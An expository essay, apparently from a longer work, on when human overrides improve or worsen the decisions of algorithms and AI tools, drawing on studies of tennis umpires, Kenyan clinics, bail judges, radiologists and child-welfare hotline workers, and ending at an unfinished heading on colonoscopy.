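The case for letting a system overrule a person is strongest when its evidence will not fail for the same reason as the person's and no single broken part can corrupt that evidence. It also depends on the person having too little time to work out who is right, and on someone who does know being able to stop the system easily. A narrow task helps because engineers can test it thoroughly, but it is not enough, since MCAS had a narrow task too. Designers also have to consider what happens when the system acts unnecessarily. An unnecessary climb is usually harmless to a fighter jet, but an unnecessary dive soon after take-off can kill everyone on board.

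Most machine learning systems that check people do not meet these conditions. A system that comments on any diagnosis has a very broad task, and it usually relies on notes written by the doctor it is checking. If she forgets to record a symptom, the system cannot consider it. She also normally has minutes to think, so a warning is more likely to be enough.

### Tennis umpires under review

People who know that a system is checking them may become careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes, or more careful because they want to avoid embarrassment. Professional tennis offers a good test, because cameras recorded where each ball landed whether or not anyone questioned the umpire's call.

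From 2006, tennis players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's call. Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from camera images, then displayed the landing point on a stadium screen, and its result replaced the call if the call was wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared umpires' initial calls in 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them.

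Umpires became more willing to call close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

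The study found no sign that umpires became careless. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower when players could challenge calls, a difference that could be due to chance. The shift between the two kinds of error is less certain than it first appears, because nobody assigned Hawk-Eye to tournaments at random. Among the tournaments that Almog and colleagues observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and could also be due to chance. But they found the same behaviour within matches, where umpires were more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed an "out" call.

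The shift matters because players challenged only some of the mistakes. Hawk-Eye corrected about a third of the mistaken "in" calls within 100 millimetres of the line. Suppose it corrected the same share of the closest ones. Of 1,000 balls landing just outside the line, umpires would wrongly call 250 in if there were no challenges. If challenges didn't change how umpires made calls, corrections would leave about 166 mistakes. But with challenges, umpires wrongly call 336 in, and about 222 mistakes remain after corrections. The extra mistakes cancel two thirds of the expected benefit for balls landing just out, though there are fewer mistakes than expected for balls landing just in.

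Whether the umpires' response makes the system more or less valuable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues estimate that if "in" and "out" mistakes were equally bad and correcting them cost nothing, the response would justify spending 32% more on the system than the umpires' old behaviour would. If an uncorrected "in" mistake were more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" mistake, the response would make the system less valuable than expected. Similarly, if a system publicly corrected radiologists who ordered unnecessary biopsies, they might order fewer and miss more cancers, which is a much worse mistake.

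### An AI consultant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' academic training and a year's internship see most patients without a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes as they write. A green mark means the tool found no problem, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must read it before continuing but may then ignore it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician who thought a baby had a cold until a yellow alert pointed out his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and found signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed.

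*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

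The trial that Gupta mentioned in the Hindustan Times was designed to test whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, AI Consult. Reviewers of 2,000 records again found better care with the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

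The trial mainly measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but their results were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. WEMU reports the 23% as a fall in treatment failures, though the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group. If patients there were more likely to do badly regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

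Treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial suggests that a large benefit to patients is unlikely, but a small one is still possible and might justify the cost of four cents a patient.

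### Why people ignore warnings

*Alarm fatigue*, the tendency to stop heeding alarms after too many of them, is often a reasonable response to a poor system. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 visits involve a serious mistake, and a system detects 18 of them but also gives false alarms in 10% of the other visits. Clinicians then get 98 false alarms and only 18 true ones, so they may act on just one alarm in five and correct about 4 mistakes. Now suppose the system's designers raise the alarm threshold, so that it detects only 14 mistakes but gives just 10 false alarms. This less sensitive system would prevent more harm, because clinicians might act on four alarms in five and correct about 11 mistakes.

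During testing, Penda's designers found that red alerts kept appearing because details of a patient's history were missing. Acting on every alert would have required clinicians to change too much about how they worked, so the designers relaxed the threshold. Even so, 45% of visits triggered a red alert at first. The figure fell to 35% during the 2025 study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes. However, Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could also erode clinicians' skills.

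Clinicians in the trial fully followed the advice from red alerts in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. False alarms cannot fully explain this, because a panel that reviewed 1,000 red alerts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

Some warnings come too late to be useful. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians were uncomfortable changing a plan they had already explained to the patient. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda moved the checks earlier in the visit, coached clinicians, and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Clinicians then left far fewer of these alerts unresolved. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have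 weakened its effect on patients.

Ignoring a warning can be very costly. Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, reports that two patients died during the 2025 study whose deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red ones. But making the system warn people more often would not necessarily help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice given after someone has made a judgement can improve it only by contradicting it, and that people take time to resolve a contradiction. They therefore recommend that a system withhold advice that is not worth that time. In a simplified form, it should warn only when

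*a* × (*p*ₕ − *p*ₛ) × *L* > *c*

*a* is the chance that the person will follow the warning, and *p*ₕ and *p*ₛ are the chances that the person and the system are wrong when they disagree. *L* is the harm from a mistake, as in the referral rule, but *c* is now the cost of dealing with the warning. Suppose the person is wrong in 70% of disagreements and the system in 30%, the person follows half of the warnings, and each warning costs $20 of the person's time. The system should warn about a $2,000 mistake, because that warning is worth $400, but not about a $50 mistake, because that warning is worth only $10. Wolczynski and colleagues tested their fuller method with real data but simulated people, so it still needs a trial in a workplace.

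Penda could also have made its red alerts binding. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and considered the advice in 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians would have had to follow that advice. That is far fewer than the 716 cases in which the panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified, but one dangerous prescription can do more harm than dozens of missed tests, and the panel did not see the patients. Clinics usually have time for a second opinion, so it would be safer to let a clinician reject a red alert only if a colleague agrees. If clinicians rejected alerts as often as in the trial, a clinic with 20 red alerts a day would need about five second opinions.

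## Do human overrides correct the system or add error?

A clinician who rejects a red alert may have information about the patient that the system lacks, or she may be making the mistake the system was built to catch. All four positions on oversight depend on which of these is more common. For a task with two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

### How often an override has to be right

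Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *v* the share of cases in which people override it, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a correct one is always a false reversal. The final accuracy is therefore

*a* + *v* × *q* − *v* × (1 − *q*) = *a* + *v*(2*q* − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, however accurate the system is. Suppose the system is right about 900 of 1,000 cases and people override 80 of them. If 30% of the overrides are right, they correct 24 mistakes and add 56, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%. If 60% are right, they correct 48 and add 32, so accuracy rises to 91.6%.

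If a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and people override 80 of its outputs, they must correct 40 of the mistakes and change only 40 of the 900 correct outputs to break even. Someone who chose the 80 cases at random would correct about 8 mistakes. Breaking even is harder when the system is better. If it is right 99% of the time, 80 overrides can correct at most 10 mistakes, and accuracy falls to 93% or lower. Overrides can't improve accuracy if people make them more than twice as often as the system is wrong.

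The test changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let *M* be the harm from missing a disease and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Changing the system's "healthy" to "disease" prevents a miss if the person is right and causes a false alarm if she is wrong. If *q* is the share of these overrides that are right, they do more good than harm when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, or when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, more than 10% of them must be right. For changes from "disease" to "healthy", the harms are reversed and more than 90% must be right. A hospital that counted all its overrides together might find that half were right and conclude that they made no difference, even though changes to "disease" were reducing harm and changes to "healthy" were increasing it.

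### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best argument for overrides. He imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If we then hear that the professor has just broken his leg, we should ignore the equation, because too few people in its data would have had a broken leg for it to account for one. Many other facts are also too rare for a formula to account for, but someone who knows the case may notice them at once.

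But a broken leg is an unusually good reason to override, because anyone can check it and it makes it almost certain that the professor won't go out. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 of these forecasts, 900 of them correct, and finds 5 professors with broken legs whom the equation wrongly expected to go out. If she overrides only those 5, accuracy rises to 90.5%. If she also overrides 75 forecasts for weaker reasons, such as that a professor looked tired at lunch, and is right about 19 of them, then 24 of her 80 overrides are right, the same 30% as in the earlier example, and accuracy falls to 86.8%. She will probably remember the broken legs better than the overrides she got wrong.

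Whether people improve on a system therefore depends on how often they have such facts and whether they can tell them apart from weaker ones.

### Bail decisions

Bail is a good test because judges have a narrow legal task. They must release most defendants before trial while limiting *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the much rarer recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

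Nobody can calculate *q* directly from these records, because they do not show how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. By the study's figures, slightly more than half of the overrides detained someone the algorithm would have released.

Judges also differ in how many people they release, and a strict judge may see less misconduct among defendants simply because she releases fewer of them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with what would have occurred had she released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more people, but agreed with its ranking, would match it exactly, so any difference in misconduct must come from ranking the defendants differently.

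This comparison still required an estimate of what the detained defendants would have done. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. For defendants below that score, Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate under each judge against the share that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. They repeated this for a range of scores.

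About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody.

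These results depend on the extended lines. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the lines don't have to extend far. If they are extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with the best and worst cases allowed for beyond that, the share of judges who did worse is still at least 87%.

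### What the better judges knew

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group is larger than the 10% and probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and years of experience did not explain the difference in performance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

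Both groups weighed the facts the algorithm used, such as age and previous arrests, similarly. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models' decisions would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore probably came from information the algorithm did not use. In this court, that information was mostly in the printed report, and judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

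The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people with a violent charge or an aggravating factor noted on the report, both of which predicted misconduct. In a survey about when they would demand money for bail, the weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could pay.

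The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing the case of someone accused of committing murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. Such a case is vivid but, unlike a broken leg that justifies overriding a prediction, it reveals almost nothing about the next defendant.

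Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they imposed rather than from forecasting. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions kept people out of trouble, the judges were changing the outcome as well as predicting it. The algorithm could not do this because it only recommended whether to detain or release.

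A city might want to let only the better judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably. A judge's results in the first half of her cases did predict her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so a court with more data might manage it. It couldn't use the override rate as a shortcut, because that rate did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. (In a study of hiring that they cite, managers who overrode recommendations often did end up with worse hires.)

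### An earlier study and a randomised trial

The best-known earlier study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone. It left open whether a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation can improve on it. Angelova and colleagues followed that study in holding the release rate constant, and also tried its more sophisticated kind of model in place of the city's simple points system. They estimated that the change of model would reduce misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points, and that 95% of the judges did worse than the new model.

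A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature. In the other half, the judge decided without them.

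This trial had missing outcomes too, because nobody knows how the people who had to post bail would have behaved if released on signature. Random assignment solves this problem for one comparison, the difference in unnecessary demands for bail between the two halves. Both halves should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble after a release on signature, say *N* in every 1,000. Suppose judges release 500 of these people on signature without the recommendation and 520 with it. The unnecessary demands for bail then number *N* − 500 in one half and *N* − 520 in the other, so the recommendation has prevented 20 per 1,000 people, whatever *N* is.

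In the trial, judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often they demanded bail unnecessarily or released someone who then committed a new crime. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it would clearly have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. The judges' decisions were better than the algorithm's if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better.

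This result is compatible with the finding that most judges rank defendants worse than an algorithm. That finding holds the release rate constant, which removes the effect of strictness, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judges' decisions. An algorithm may rank people well and still lead to unnecessary bail because somebody set its threshold too low. Judges who override it then do some good without knowing anything special about the defendants, but the county could get much of the same benefit by changing the threshold once. Ben-Michael and colleagues also stress that their results illustrate the method and are not the trial's final analysis.

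### How radiologists use an AI's prediction

Doctors usually know more about a patient than the system does. Before their fact-checking experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring ran one with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. According to Angelova and colleagues, the AI's predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information.

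The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16. She should arrive at a chance of 80%. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by only 4 (the square root of 16) and arrives at 50%. She may then override a prediction she should have accepted.

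In the model that best described the radiologists' behavior, they made a second mistake by ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a radiologist and the AI are both responding to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little new evidence.

Kovach and colleagues doubt that people discount an AI's advice in such a regular way. The model predicts that advice will move people most when they are unsure, but in the researchers' age-guessing experiment, it moved people most when it contradicted a confident first opinion. Two other models predicted the answers better. The participants weren't doctors and saw only a one-line recommendation, so radiologists may behave differently. It would be worrying if radiologists behaved the same way, because someone who knows about a broken leg is confident and disagrees with the system, and so would be among the people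 its advice moves most.

### Overrides in a hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied overrides in ordinary practice at a large hospital system. The hospital system introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022 to detect *pulmonary embolism*, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of patients without treatment and fewer than 10% with it.

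Radiologists and the AI disagreed about 3.3% of the 53,880 scans with an AI prediction, almost equally often in each direction. The AI flagged only about a tenth of the scans, so radiologists rejected about 16% of its flags but found a clot in fewer than 2% of the scans it had cleared.

A few of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and the results differed between the two kinds of override. When only the radiologist had seen a clot on the first scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI found one on the second in 54% of cases, the radiologist alone found one again in 31%, and both found one in 15%. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, neither found a clot on the second scan in 65% of cases, both found one in 31%, and the AI alone never flagged one again.

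Clots can dissolve, so the second scans don't establish that more than half of the added diagnoses were wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, they both saw one again on only 36% of second scans. A clot on the second scan may also be new. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan so soon, and their doctors probably had some reason to be worried. The reported percentages and test statistics also imply very small groups, with 48 patients whose clot only the radiologist had seen and 26 whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected.

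Even with better data, overrides that add a diagnosis would need a different standard from overrides that reject a flag. If a missed clot is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, radiologists can justify adding a diagnosis when at least 10% of such overrides are right, but they should be right at least 90% of the time when they reject a flag. A true success rate of 65% for rejected flags would be far too low.

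The radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, although some still rejected half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did not know which patients had clots, so they could not tell whether the radiologists had learned to trust a good system or had fallen into automation bias.

### Evidence from many experiments

Tasks in laboratory experiments usually have known answers, so researchers can measure how well the person, the AI and the two together perform. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments mostly tested how people use the power to override.

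The experiments measured success in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale by dividing the difference in average performance by the standard deviation, which measures how much performance varies. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which is augmentation. There was no synergy, because they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

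The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same AI accuracy and interface, people alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine 55% of the time. Together with the AI they reached 69%, below the AI's 73%. By the override formula, if people had changed the AI's answer on 20% of the reviews, only 40% of those changes would have been right.

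Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is a problem for systems that organisations adopt because people do the task badly. These systems belong to the group in which the human and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes almost none of the studies from the earlier version. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the results, and they will keep adding new papers.

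| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Results that also measured the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Pair compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) |

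Two nearly separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, found the same pattern. The shortfall is larger in the update, but the two intervals overlap widely, so the difference is not good evidence that people now work less well with AI.

The evidence against synergy is more limited than the 1,955 results suggest. Only 171 of them, about 9%, came from experiments that measured the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Synergy also varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 94% of that variation to something other than chance, such as differences in tasks, people and AI systems. The average across such different experiments is a poor guide to what will happen in one hospital.

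Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, and that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of either. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more skilled people. The automated method may also have introduced errors, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

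If the law requires a doctor to decide, augmentation, meaning that she decides better with the system than without it, is a good reason to give her the system. But a hospital that is free to choose who has the last word needs to know how the doctor using the system compares with the system alone. Most of the experiments in the update did not make that comparison.

### What an organisation would need to record

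A hospital can make this comparison for its own doctors if it records each doctor's judgement before she sees the system's output, any override and the outcome. It can then compare the doctor alone, the system alone and the final decision on the same patients. It can also distinguish a doctor who already agreed with the system from one who deferred to it. Kovach and colleagues collected first judgements in their experiment by asking people for a probability, showing them the recommendation and then letting them revise their answer.

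Recording a first judgement takes time, and a doctor who has recorded one may be reluctant to change her mind. The hospital could therefore ask for first judgements only in a random sample of cases and check whether the final decisions in that sample differ from those in the other cases.

Outcomes are harder to collect when the decision prevents them from being observed, as detention does. A court that assigns cases to judges at random can use the method from the bail study. A hospital could offer a second test to a random sample of patients about whom the doctor and the system disagreed, regardless of which prevailed. To measure how accurate the final decisions are, it should also include patients about whom they agreed, because a mistake that both make doesn't lead to an override.

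About 100 overrides with known outcomes would be enough to estimate *q* to within roughly 10 percentage points. If doctors override 8% of cases, the hospital would need about 1,250 cases. Judging individual doctors would take much longer. After the AI arrived, radiologists in the embolism study each read about 10 of these scans a month on average and disagreed with the AI on 3.3% of scans. At that rate, a typical radiologist would need about 24 years to make 100 overrides.

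Pooling the overrides by direction and by the reason the doctor gave at the time would be more practical. The hospital might learn that overrides based on an earlier scan are usually right and that those based on a general impression are usually wrong. It could act on that long before it knew which doctors were best at overruling the system.

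## Can reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

To override a system well, a person has to notice when it is wrong, and this becomes harder as the system improves. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of those errors but also reverses 3% of the 980 correct outputs, adding about 29 new errors. With the 10 she missed, the total is about 39, almost twice as many as without review.

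To break even, she could reverse only 10 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1%. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she reverses, review reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The same reviewer would help a worse system. If it made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, she would correct 50 and add 27, leaving 77. At these rates, she removes more errors than she adds only when the system is wrong in more than about 5.7% of cases, so her review can become harmful as the system improves.

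She could respond by overriding less often, but then she needs much better evidence. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the odds are 49 to 1 that any given output is correct. To justify an override, whatever she notices must be more than 49 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the figure is 999. The reviewer in the example overrides 50% of wrong outputs and 3% of correct ones, a ratio of only about 17. (These figures assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.)

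### An impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic control system and takes over if it fails. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The system is faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot repeat its calculations as it works and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company bought the system because human judgement was not good enough, it has little reason to trust the operator's sense of what is acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

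Reviewers also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

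The control system can even hide a fault by compensating for it. As a cooling pipe clogs, for example, the controller may open a valve wider and keep the temperature normal until the valve can open no further. The operator must then take over a plant in an unusual state, which requires more skill than routine operation. But his skills have faded because he rarely uses them, and his successors may never have learned them.

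Bainbridge's argument is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. If a system marks a tiny fracture on an X-ray, a doctor who had missed it can look at that spot and may see it at once. But if the system wrongly reports no fracture, she must search the whole image to catch the error, just as she would without the system.

### Automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake people make when they rely too much on a machine. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission when they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The research reviewed in the paper found more automation bias when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when people had to answer to others for their decisions.

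The same research describes an opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. A reviewer who misses half of a system's errors and reverses 3% of its correct outputs trusts it too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling her to be more sceptical would probably lead her to correct more errors but also to reverse more correct outputs.

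*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

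An attentive reviewer may still miss an error because she would have made it herself. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports on 416 people who answered questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people, working without help, correctly answered roughly 76% of the questions that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong.

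The researchers chose tasks that models often fail, so the figures do not show how people would do with a system that is right 99% of the time. The overlap could well be worse with such a system. Its designers will have fixed many of the errors that people noticed and reported, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that people tend to miss.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The AI was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, then five, then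 none. For the last ten sounds, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, a further clue that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. In the first ten, they did worse than the AI, which made only one error, so they must have reversed at least 9% of its correct outputs. Once the AI became less reliable, they did better than it did, which means they caught some of its errors. But in the last ten cases, when every output was wrong, they still accepted the AI's answer 42% of the time.

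Half of the participants had to judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Their first judgements were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their final answers became less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers to agree with a broken system. They also became less confident in their first judgements. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement rather than the AI's.

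In the last ten cases, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Judging first clearly did not protect them from error, but it may not have made them less accurate either. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so a difference of this size in one set of cases could be due to chance.

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

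Real failures may be harder to notice, because they can develop more slowly and doctors are busier. But doctors normally have a patient to examine and other tests to consult. The experiment also provides little evidence about specialists. Experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians.

A hospital might accept some false reversals as insurance against a breakdown like this. Suppose the reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly reverses 3% of correct decisions normally adds a net 19 errors per 1,000 cases. If the system broke down and was wrong half the time, she would correct 250 errors per 1,000 cases and add 15, a net reduction of 235. The system would have to be broken about one day in 13 for her work to do more good than harm. An audit of 100 cases would reveal such a breakdown long before it had affected that many days.

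### What the child-welfare workers could see

People are better at noticing a system's errors when they have something to check it against. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the calls with the highest risk of a child being taken into care, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating those.

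For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, including zeros where a family did have a record. Some of the scores it showed were therefore wrong, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at recognising when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The county accepted for services more than half of the families it investigated after calls with scores that were too low, compared with 15% for other calls in the same range. This suggests the workers had picked out families who needed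 attention.

These workers could check the tool against what the caller had said and the family's records in the county's database, neither of which the fault affected. If the fault made the tool count no previous reports about a child, a worker could open the file and find six. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording that the AI had supposedly classified, so when they disagreed with the AI, they could rely only on their own hearing.

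The child-welfare workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who joined later would do as well.

The study does not show that the workers noticed the fault. A worker who weighed both the score and the file would have investigated fewer of the wrongly flagged families anyway, because their files were less alarming. This could explain how the workers partly made up for the fault in individual cases, apparently without realising that the tool was broken. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls, although what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

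Wrong inputs are also relatively easy to catch, since anyone with the correct file can see them. The file would have been less help if the tool had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right records.

### Colonoscopy without AI

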